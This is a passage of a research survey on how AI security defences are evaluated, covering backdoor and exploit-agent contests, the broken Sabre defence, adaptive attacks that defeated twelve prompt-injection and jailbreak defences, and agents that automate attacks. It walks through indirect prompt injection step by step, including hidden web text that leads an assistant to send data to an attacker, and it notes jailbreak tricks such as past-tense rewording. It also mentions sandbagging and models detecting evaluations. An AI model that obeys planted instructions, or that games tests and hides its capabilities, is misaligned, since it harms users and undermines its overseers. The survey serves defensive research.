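Marzetta's error was 0.044, compared with 0.150 for the organisers' baseline. An entry of all zeros had an error of 0.173, partly because a trigger could leave some of the three measurement channels untouched. Only half of the 217 teams beat the all-zero entry. About a third beat the baseline, largely because one entrant had published a good solution that others copied, so the number of teams is a poor measure of how many independent ideas the contest tested. Marzetta had also assumed that a person had drawn the triggers and would choose simple shapes. That assumption was sensible for winning the contest, but a real attacker could choose an irregular shape.

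Anti-BAD was about repairing language models with backdoors. Entrants had no training data, no clean copy of the model and no description of the attack. The score for each of six tasks was the geometric mean of usefulness and resistance to the backdoor, which punishes a lopsided repair. For example, 90% on both gives 90, while 99% and 50% give only 70. Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) lists the final results:

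| | Average score | Two text generation tasks | Two English classification tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT, the winner | 90.98 | 90.86, 92.43 | 95.49, 95.83 |
| Model trained on clean data | 87.45 | 87.29, 89.44 | 88.15, 91.86 |
| Baseline | 81.15 | 91.20, 92.87 | 75.73, 75.20 |

The baseline averaged the weights of several backdoored models. Since each had a different backdoor, averaging probably diluted them all. The baseline beat the winner on both text generation tasks, so the winner's advantage came from classification. Three of the nine teams in the final ranking did worse than the baseline.

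The Anti-BAD Challenge's final test lasted a week, and its *Competition Rules* required each solution to finish within 24 hours on a single graphics processor. This limit favours methods an ordinary user could afford. But the organisers had planted the backdoors beforehand, so attackers had no chance to design one that would survive the winning repair.

In the third contest, entrants built AI agents that break into other software. Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026) explains that each agent had 15 minutes and $10 of computing credit to exploit a known vulnerability. Entrants could practise on ten of the cases, and the organisers kept ten hidden. The published score is the average over all 20, from which the hidden score follows:

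| Team | All cases | Practice cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberForge | 4.35 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Lyraix AI | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DeoGaze | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| SafeAI | 3.65 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Hestia | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Lyraix AI came second but would have won on the hidden cases alone, which better indicate how an agent would perform on new software. Even the hidden cases may overstate the agents' abilities, because all the vulnerabilities were already public and the language models behind the agents could have been trained on descriptions of them.

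TikTok and the privacy company Oblivious hosted PET-ARENA, another privacy contest. Entrants attacked a database designed to answer questions about groups of people while protecting each individual's privacy. OpenUK's *PET ARENA CTF Competition* advertised €7,000 in prizes and career mentoring, for people based in the EU only. TikTok said entrants had to apply, with a portfolio if they had one. In the first season, all entrants attacked the same system. For the second, in July 2026, the hosts planned to have entrants attack each other's defences, according to WeAreDevelopers' *PET ARENA Season 2*.

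### Entrants from outside universities

People from companies did well in several of these contests. Besides the Exness team and Marzetta, they included ten of the prizewinners who became co-authors of the LLMail-Inject paper, who worked at the security companies Trend Micro (in Taiwan and elsewhere) and SK Shieldus (in South Korea). Microsoft staff and university researchers were among the winners of the 2024 chatbot contest. The runners-up in the Trojan Horse Hunt were students from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna.

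The prizes were often too small to explain the effort entrants made. Marzetta's prize was $600, though Open Philanthropy provided a $50,000 fund for the 2022 NeurIPS contest and also paid for the prizes in the 2024 chatbot contest. Co-authorship may have mattered more, especially to people who normally work with an employer's private data. In a contest, the organisers supply the data and write most of the paper.

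## Where adaptive evaluation was kept and where it lapsed, 2020 to 2026

Contest organisers could recruit hundreds of people to attack a defence, but a conference reviewer usually had only the authors' own tests to judge it by. By 2020 nearly all defence papers included an adaptive attack, but many of these attacks were weak and few reviewers had the experience to notice. Researchers therefore tried to build standard tests that anyone could run.

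### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on a classifier. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients. The settings are the same for every model and dataset, so a defender can't pick settings that make an attack fail. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right after all four attacks. Croce and Hein found that some of the four did very badly against certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

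The two versions of PGD differ in what they try to increase. The usual measure of error converts a network's scores into probabilities. If the scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the calculated gradient is zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The second version instead increases

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the correct class scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 4. The value is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 4) = −0.75, and the attack succeeds once it rises above zero. Multiplying all the scores by 100 still gives −0.75, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient.

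RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences for image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in *RobustBench* that it had evaluated more than 120 models by 2021. The benchmark generally admits only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same answer to the same image, and don't run a search loop before answering. These rules exclude the designs behind all three kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. The benchmark makes an exception for defences with concrete guarantees, such as randomized smoothing.

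The rules make the scores easier to trust, but they also favour adversarial training over unfamiliar ideas. Because people may design defences to pass a fixed test, the organisers ask for adaptive attacks too. They list AutoAttack's figure alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, and mark entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

Carlini included a copy of the CIFAR-10 table from about 2024 in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models. The top network in that copy classified 71.07% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.27% without an attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% and 87.3% in 2017. The newer network's designers added 50 million synthetic images to its training data, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures. Other networks have probably passed 71.07% since then. This is real progress, but it took years and covers only small changes to small pictures.

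### The same attack in different libraries

Most researchers download their attacks instead of writing them, and a faulty copy makes a defence look strong. *AttackBench* (2024) describes a system that tests the attacks themselves by running each one on the same networks with the same query limit. For each network and each size of change to the input, it finds the lowest accuracy that the attacks achieve together, and it scores each attack by how close it comes to that accuracy across all sizes. A score of 100% means the attack matches the best known result at every size, though a better attack may exist.

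In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) reported results for 102 attacks on nine networks. The team included Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, who had studied evasion since before deep learning made it popular. One of the best attacks was APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's implementation of APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attributed such gaps to small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of error measure. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions or had bugs in their handling of labels.

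A defender who used the weaker copy of the attack could follow the 2019 checklist honestly and still report a robust accuracy that was far too high. A reviewer who saw only the attack's name in the paper would have no reason to object.

### Sabre at a leading security conference

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a defence called Sabre for 2024. Sabre tries to clean an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10, under the usual limit of 8 brightness levels, succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of the evaluation code, which raised the attack success rate from 11% to 100%.

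Several of the published results should have warned the reviewers:

| Reported result | Problem |
|---|---|
| About 93% accuracy when every pixel can change by half the brightness range | The attacker can turn any picture grey |
| 83.57% accuracy on speech with no attack, 95.68% after 20 steps of PGD | The attacker could do more damage by doing nothing |
| Higher accuracy after 100 steps of PGD than after a one-step attack | More steps should do more damage |
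| About 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on digits | Other researchers had measured about 90% |

Spotting these problems doesn't require understanding Sabre. The first and third are on the 2019 checklist, and anyone who knows the standard result can spot the last. Carlini gave the checklist and an image of the paper to GPT-4, which correctly explained the first two. He told it which paragraph or figure to look at, so this doesn't show that it would have found them unaided.

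The developers had also written that Sabre resisted adaptive attacks almost as well as weak ones, meaning that AutoAttack did no better than PGD. But AutoAttack is the same for every defence, and its creators had described it as a complement to adaptive attacks. It was meant to make weak evaluations rarer, but the developers treated it as a reason to skip the most important test, an attack adapted to Sabre.

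The faulty line misused Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the technique for replacing a useless gradient with an approximate one. Sabre's cleaning step already had a useful gradient, and the code replaced it with a worse one. After Carlini corrected this, the developers changed their code three times, and he broke each new version:

| Version | Developers' change | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
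|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | Removed the unnecessary approximation | 0% |
| Second | Added a rounding step | Approximated the gradient of that step | 0% |
| Third | Changed about 300 lines, with new rounding | Ignored the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

The second result comes from a network that Carlini trained himself because the developers had not yet supplied one. In that version, the rounding step's gradient pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere, so PGD moved in the wrong direction. The developers first told him that rounding was a necessary part of the original defence, and later that the code without it matched their original experiments.

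They also gave a formal reply, which he printed in full. They had taken an adaptive attack to mean choosing the best of several attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed for Sabre to future work. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre filtering noisy inputs more strongly. That might be why those attacks failed, but an attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so the worst-case accuracy can't be above the 83.57% accuracy on unchanged inputs. They considered attacks without gradients outside their threat model, although an attacker who has the gradients doesn't have to use them.

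Carlini concluded that qualified reviewers should easily have identified the flaws, and suspected that bold claims are tempting to accept. Sabre was the second such defence at the conference in two years. The two papers show that experience in security was not enough to keep the committee from accepting flawed defences, even when the evidence was in the paper's own tables, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

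### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025 many researchers had moved from image classifiers to language models, and most of them had stopped using adaptive evaluation. They tested defences on fixed collections of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran general-purpose attack programs with little computing time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged this worse than research on image classifiers had been a decade earlier.

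They took twelve recent defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new rates were above 90% for most of the twelve. The table gives one example of each kind of defence:

| Kind of defence | Example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
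| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Designers often choose or train a defence using the same kinds of attack they later test it on, so a low success rate may show only that the defence works against those kinds.

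The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the participants because it sets many people's combined efforts against one program, but it shows that a defence can pass a good automated test and still fail. Nasr and colleagues advised researchers to try to break their own defences by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

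"The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) tested twelve defences. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, because the language models used to judge success can themselves be fooled. They did not choose the defences at random or use the same test for all twelve, so their results give neither a failure rate for the field nor a ranking. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They conceded that a company might still want a detector that stops careless attackers.

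The study involved people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and the contest organiser HackAPrompt. Carlini and Tramèr, who had led much of the earlier work, were among them. Nasr presented the study at a June 2026 conference run by Stanford Security Lab (2026), where Carlini, Tramèr and Papernot gave keynotes. Some of the same few people were still setting the standard of evidence for a field that had grown enormously.

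### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues were more pessimistic in the ICML 2026 version of their position paper, now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argued that weak evaluations had already held back work on image classifiers, and that language models made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier, which succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image is within the limit. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and even people may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. There is also no natural limit on the prompt, since a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model. At the other extreme, getting a model to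 repeat harmful text that the user supplied technically succeeds but reveals nothing new.

Membership inference is difficult for different reasons. A model trained on reviews and Wikipedia may be able to summarize the plot of *Harry Potter* without having been trained on the book. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so researchers often can't tell which texts were in it.

The proofs behind certified defences depend on an exact statement of what the attacker may change and what counts as a failure. Without such a statement, defenders mostly train on known attacks or add filters, and can't say how much protection these provide against new attacks.

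To evaluate a defence, researchers often ask a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the defence is a filter that resembles the judge, the two may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look nearly perfect. A model can also score well by refusing everything, so researchers have to measure how useful it is across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies update their models without notice, which prevents others from repeating a test. For work on backdoors, a clean comparison may require training another large model, at a cost of millions of dollars.

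Rando and colleagues also considered four objections:

- Researchers may be struggling because they have finally turned to real security problems. They could set artificial limits for language models too, but most have chosen not to.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks. A classifier has to recognize a cat in some pictures and not others, while a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. But a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions.
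- Several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. The authors agreed that this has helped users, but warned that secret and complicated systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are harder to attack. The authors accepted that this may be true on average, but saw little improvement against the strongest attacks.

The last reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the title. If researchers can't measure robustness reliably, they can't show that it has stopped improving. The paper better supports its more cautious conclusion that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. Prompt injection also fits the argument less well than jailbreaks do. As the authors acknowledged, the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making an assistant send an unauthorized email, and a program can check whether that happened.

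### The cost of checking other people's work

Researchers had broken more than 50 published defences for earlier models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), another position paper, argued that this was unlikely to happen again with language models. Even the smallest ones in the usual benchmarks have about 7 billion parameters, and attacks on them are slow, so many academics would lack the money or the incentive to test a rival's defence.

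A useful check from the 2019 checklist had also stopped working for language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. Attacks on language models usually have no limits, but automated ones still often fail, so a reviewer can't tell from a failure whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

Schwinn and colleagues proposed breaking the problem into measurable parts. Researchers could, for example, test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or a company could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input. Everyone would then know that a successful input exists and that finding the key counts as success. Schwinn and colleagues also wanted shared leaderboards and more work on open models, whose versions stay fixed.

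The proposal for simple tests included the caveat that they could miss important attacks. Researchers had found by hand that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Real products also have filters and other protections around the model. The proposal therefore works best for comparing attack methods, with separate tests of whole systems. Even a precise goal needs careful scoring, as the 2023 contest on planted triggers showed.

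The prediction about outside tests has so far been half right. Outside tests have continued. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences within the year, and according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), another group got past all eight prompt injection defences it tested. But many of the people behind the larger study worked at leading AI companies, which fits the concern about resources.

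### AI agents as attackers of defences

AI agents could reduce the human work these tests require. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it and uses the results to decide what to do next. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could read a defence's code and produce images that fool it, as Carlini and others had been doing by hand since 2017.

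To find defences to test, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 with distinct image defences and public code. After several hours of work on each, they could run the defences from only 46 papers. Most of the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. Most authors were publishing their code by 2020, but this does little to help reviewers if they cannot run it.

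The benchmark has 51 implementations from those papers, and 24 simplified ones from a course on testing robustness. The agent works in four steps:

1. Get the defence to classify pictures in a standard form.
2. Make its gradients usable.
3. Try a one-step attack to see whether the gradients help.
4. Extend this to a repeated attack.

An agent succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its normal level. Of the 51 defences with original code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 and the second for 22, and broke 11. Most of its failures therefore came before it attacked anything. No model in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

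The published scores rose within months. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML that July, the results were:

| | Course versions broken | Original code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the tidy course versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of the original ones that the other model did. Testing on the course versions alone would not have shown this difference. These are the benchmark's latest published scores, but agents have become much more capable since mid-2025, so 37% is a poor guide to what they could do by late 2026.

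The success rule is also lenient, since a defence that falls from 90% accuracy to 44% counts as broken. The team may not have run every defence with its best settings, so a successful attack doesn't necessarily refute the original paper. Some agents may have seen published attacks on these defences during training, although giving them the attack papers made little difference in the first tests.

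The next step was to have agents invent attack methods. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models and had them write new ones, test them, study the results and try again. An agent could repeat this about 100 times in a run. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the agents' best method succeeded on 80% of harmful requests not used to develop it, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

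The team also tested the new methods on Meta SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The attacks only had to make the model output one chosen word, the kind of simple, measurable objective that Schwinn and colleagues recommended. The best new method succeeded every time, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time, even after the team had tuned it.

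The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the collection of earlier methods. The comparison also depends on the test conditions. Panfilov and colleagues' abstract on ICML's website gives older results for the safety filter, at most 10% for existing methods and 40% for the agent's, both far below the later figures.

Panfilov and colleagues argued that this kind of automated research should be the minimum test for a new defence, because it automates the adaptive attack. Their experiment on the safety filter supports this, since the agent developed its methods against that filter. The more impressive result on Meta SecAlign doesn't, because the agent developed that method on unrelated models and never adapted it to the defence. That method is closer to a better AutoAttack, which is still a valuable test, but a defence can pass it and fail against an attacker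 who studies how the defence works.

Agents have weakened the cost objection without removing it. In the first version of AutoAdvExBench, attacking a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. Attacks on language models need more computing. *Claudini* allowed $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. A chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second would take

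$$\frac{10^{18}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2{,}500 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 40 minutes, though a model of this size normally needs several such chips just to hold it. Many university groups could afford that. They would still need code that runs, a reliable way to judge success, and access to the model's parameters, which companies usually keep private.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, published in April 2026, concluded that most security evaluations of AI agents still used a fixed attack. Most also did not report how often a defence blocked legitimate actions. This rate matters because a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also blocks 40% of legitimate actions would be of little use.

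Some newer defences restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognize malicious text. In June, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) set out a test of these defences in which the attacker knows the restrictions and adapts to them. The test also measures how useful the agent remains and how often it asks the user for approval, since a user who gets too many requests may stop reading them. Nobody yet knew whether these defences would withstand attacks better than the earlier ones.

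By the autumn, several papers were using adaptive attacks, but the effort put into them varied widely. *RATION* (2026) gives the attacker a description of the defence, feedback after each attempt and up to 200 runs per task. *APEX* (2026) optimizes each of three published attacks against the defence before the final test. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the November study of web agents, gives the attacker at most ten rounds.

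The attacks in all three can fairly be called adaptive, but ten rounds or even 200 may be too few. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the teams that got past a language model acting as judge failed an average of 506 times before succeeding. The comparison is rough because the tasks and attackers were different, but a test that stopped at 200 attempts would probably have missed many of those successes.

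## Language models, new topics and new entrants at the workshops, 2023 to 2026

Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 were meant to stop prompt injection, a subject that had reached AISec only two years earlier. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed how an attacker could take control of a chatbot without ever talking to it. Earlier prompt injections had come from the person typing. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else plants the instructions in material that the model will read later:

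1. The attacker writes instructions on a web page, in text that visitors can't see.
2. A user opens the page and asks the browser's assistant to summarize it.
3. The software puts the text of the page into the model's input, together with the user's request.
4. The model follows the hidden instructions. It may mislead the user or ask for personal details, and if it can operate other software, it may send data to the attacker.

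Greshake and colleagues' attack worked on Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also attacked code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4. A language model receives data and instructions as one stream of text, so they compared letting it read an untrusted page to running a stranger's program. They sorted the possible harms into categories from ordinary computer security, such as fraud, data theft and malware. An email assistant could spread an attack like a worm, by reading the instructions in one message and copying them into others.

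The evidence was mostly worked examples rather than measured success rates. But the attack needed no gradients and almost no technical skill or knowledge of the model, so it was much closer to what practitioners had said real attackers do. Greshake and colleagues suggested that machine learning security researchers might have been ignoring such attacks.

### From a hacker's blog to the best paper award

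Kai Greshake worked for sequire technology, a small security company in Saarbrücken, Germany, and was also at Saarland University. He had become known in 2015, as a teenager, for a hack involving MongoDB, a database system. Christoph Endres, the company's founder, recalls in Baus (2025), *How the Startup Sequire Technology Is Shaping Security Standards for Language Models*, that Greshake phoned one evening in February 2023 to say he had found something "too big for my blog". Endres rang an academic that night at CISPA, an information security research centre in the same city.

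Three CISPA researchers, Sahar Abdelnabi, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz, joined the project. They ran the first experiments and helped write a preprint within a week, according to *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation* (Koltermann, 2023). The team told OpenAI and Microsoft about the problem, but neither could fully fix it. By July the German government's information security office was advising companies to assess the risk of indirect prompt injection and to have a person approve critical actions.

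Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues presented *Not what you've signed up for* at Black Hat, a large industry conference, and as a poster at an ICML workshop on conversational AI rather than security. In November, the paper won the best paper award at AISec, the *16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2023). It was the only one of that workshop's 21 papers with a title about language models.

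Reviewers chose the winner, and Abdelnabi was one of the 60 program committee members. Committees normally keep members out of decisions on their own papers, but after months of press coverage, most reviewers probably knew who wrote this one.

### Topics at AISec from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the organisers of AISec called their subject "secure learning" and especially encouraged papers on differential privacy. They described the workshop as the only long-running venue for people working on both security and learning, whose needs other meetings did not meet (AISec (2014) is their call for papers). Two years later, AISec (2016) gave a full list of topics, which makes a comparison with later calls possible:

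| Topic | 2016 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on learning | Adversarial learning | Adversarial learning; security of deep learning | Adversarial machine learning; security of AI systems |
| Catching attackers | Spam, phishing, botnets, intrusions, malware | The same | The same without botnets, plus threat intelligence |
| Very large systems | A special theme with five topics | One topic | None |
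| CAPTCHAs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse of AI | None | One topic | One topic |
| AI agents | None | Securing agents | Containing agents; risks when several interact |
| AI safety | None | One topic, shared with ethics | A separate list of ten |

The workshops kept most of their older topics and gradually added safety topics. AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) already invited papers on the misuse of AI and on the safety and ethics of generative AI, and its *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) added the security of AI agents.

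The list in AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) goes much further, and much of its vocabulary comes from AI safety research. It includes dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon. It also includes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but would behave differently in use, and sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. The two containment and coordination topics in the table's row on agents also come from this list.

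Security reviewers may find some of these topics hard to judge because they are used to asking who the attacker is. A paper on sandbagging may have no attacker apart from the model, and researchers disagree about whether a model has aims at all. Backdoor researchers, however, already know how to look for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test presents much the same problem, although nobody planted the trigger.

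### The 2026 workshop in The Hague

AISec met on 15 November 2026, alongside CCS as usual. It accepted 39 papers, up from 24 the year before, and presented all of them as posters. The morning had 15 posters on using AI for security and privacy, and the afternoon had 24 on the security and privacy of AI. Four papers in each half also got a ten-minute talk.

Each half also had its own prize and runner-up:

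| | Using AI for security | Security of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | *Hacking Back the AI Hacker*, on prompt injection as a defence (Cracken and George Mason University) | *PromptLeaks*, on data leaking from safety filters and automated jailbreak tools (KU Leuven) |
| Runner-up | *ScopeBench*, on whether AI agents stay within the limits of a job (Dreadnode) | *Trojan Hippo Bench*, on attacks through an agent's stored memory (ETH Zurich, Berkeley and Snyk) |

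The first winner, *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), uses prompt injection against attackers. People had begun to automate break-ins with language models, which read the replies of the computers they attack. The proposed system, Mantis, detects such an attack and plants instructions in those replies to disrupt it. The attacker's model, like Bing Chat in the 2023 paper, reads text that somebody else controls.

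All four papers concern language models or the agents built on them. *ScopeBench* is closest to the new list of safety topics because it tests whether agents respect boundaries under pressure to reach a goal. None of the four titles mentions deception or sandbagging. Four papers out of 39 are too few to show whether safety researchers responded to the invitation, and gathering authors and reviewers who know a topic takes longer than adding it to the list.

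Both runners-up are benchmark papers, a category that AISec introduced in 2026. The organisers would reject a benchmark paper submitted without a working link to the benchmark, whereas in every other category they only encouraged sharing code. The stricter rule makes sense because other researchers can't use a benchmark they can't get. But a working link doesn't guarantee that the code will run. The AutoAdvExBench team had earlier managed to run only a minority of the defences with public code.

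The organisers also changed how they chose the winners. In 2023 and 2025, reviewers picked the best paper from all the submissions. In 2026, a smaller group, made up of the workshop chairs and steering committee, picked from the eight papers already selected for talks.

### New workshops and the Stanford meeting

AISec's claim to be the only venue of its kind no longer held. In July 2023, language researchers proposed a special interest group on security within the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), their main professional society. The group held its first workshop in August 2025, according to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025). The workshop was small, with 15 papers by 69 authors listed in ACL's *Proceedings of the First Workshop on LLM Security (LLMSEC)* (2025).

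Security conferences also added workshops. The NDSS Symposium hosted LAST-X, on using language models in security, and NDSS's *Workshop on LLM Assisted Security and Trust Exploration (LAST-X) 2026 Accepted Papers* (2026) includes a paper whose five authors all worked for one company, Navalabs. In September, the European security conference ESORICS was due to host RAISE, a new workshop on AI in working security systems. RAISE's *1st Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems* (2026) particularly encouraged practitioners to submit. They could write up to six pages about a failed deployment or an unexpected result and keep the right to publish it elsewhere, and the organisers promised not to penalize short papers. Unlike CAMLIS Red, RAISE also offered formal publication, for full papers of up to 12 pages.

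The Real World AI Security meeting took place at Stanford University from 23 to 25 June 2026. Stanford Security Lab's programme lists 29 talks with named speakers. Going by the first employer listed for each talk, 13 came from companies, 13 from universities and three from elsewhere. OpenAI staff described real-world attacks on AI agents, and Google staff explained how they protect office software from indirect prompt injection.

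Two other talks, by Beliz Kaleli of the security company Palo Alto Networks and Giancarlo Pellegrino of CISPA, reported indirect prompt injections found on the web. The dispute over realistic attackers had lacked this kind of evidence. Researchers described the technique in 2023 and were measuring its use by others three years later. Papernot's keynote, on computer worms powered by AI agents, developed another possibility that Greshake and colleagues had raised.

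Safety researchers also spoke to a security audience at Stanford. Giles Edkins and Joe Needham, of the research training programme MATS, presented evidence that language models often detect when they are being evaluated, and Owain Evans spoke about unexpected misbehaviour that models learn in training. AISec instead invited papers on such subjects.

Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red, the security blog that had entered the 2020 malware contest, gave one of the five keynotes, on exploiting AI agents that write code or operate a computer. The other four came from well-known researchers, including Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech. So a blog could now earn someone a keynote, as a long list of publications could, at least at a meeting built around talks. Seven of the 13 company talks have no paper linked in the programme, compared with four of the 13 from universities.

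### Who reviewed and who wrote

AISec publishes the names and employers of its reviewers, which makes it possible to check how far practitioners took part in choosing papers. These counts leave out the workshop chairs and steering committee, and put people with two employers under the first one listed:

| First-named employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 80 (65%) | 91 (64%) |
| Company | 27 (22%) | 28 (20%) |
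| Research institute or government laboratory | 17 (14%) | 20 (14%) |
| None given | 0 | 3 (2%) |
| Total | 124 | 142 |

Some of these choices are debatable. CISPA, which supplied eight of the 20 people in the third row for 2026, works much like a university. Edoardo Debenedetti is listed as "Meta & ETH Zurich" and counts as company staff, but the 2023 committee listed him under ETH Zurich alone.

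He was not unusual. At least six of the 28 company members in 2026 had reviewed for AISec or published there in the previous three years while at a university. Giorgio Severi had moved from Northeastern University to Microsoft, and Hari Venugopalan from the University of California, Davis, to Amazon. Eight of the 28 worked for Microsoft, which employs researchers who publish regularly. A company affiliation therefore does not reliably show that someone is a practitioner, and the true share of practitioners was probably below 20%.

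The authors can be counted in a similar way. Here a paper counts if at least one author listed a company among their employers:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 21 | 18 | 24 |
| Papers on language models, judging by the title | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Papers with a company author | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Committee members | 60 | 122 | 124 |
| Committee members at companies | 10 (17%) | 30 (25%) | 27 (22%) |

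More company employees joined the AISec committee while the number of papers with company authors fell almost to zero. Part of the fall came from one contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which had authors on four of the 11 papers in 2023. The numbers are small, and company staff may have sent their work elsewhere. But the pattern is not what one would expect if language models had brought many new industry authors to the workshop.

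Industry involvement is more common in the prize-winning papers than in the ordinary ones. At least one winning author worked for a company in 2023, 2025 and 2026, though both 2024 winners were at Ben-Gurion University. *E-PhishGEN*, which won in 2025, is about data for detecting phishing emails. Its authors came from the company Spritzmatter and several universities, and two of them, Mauro Conti and Giovanni Apruzzese, were on the committee that year.

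*Hacking Back the AI Hacker* shows how affiliations can mislead here too. In the October 2024 preprint, all three authors gave George Mason University as their only employer, but when the paper won a prize two years later, AISec listed Cracken first. *ScopeBench* is more clearly industry work, because all six authors were at Dreadnode.

### Too many papers for the reviewers

The number of papers on adversarial machine learning had grown greatly. Carlini used to keep a list of them, and a list from Waseda University (2026) continues it, using a classifier trained on his 13,697 entries. The classifier picked out 2,806 new papers between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026, or about eight a day. Some will be false positives, because the list includes any paper scored at 40% or more. Even so, the rate is many times what Biggio and Roli counted in 2018.

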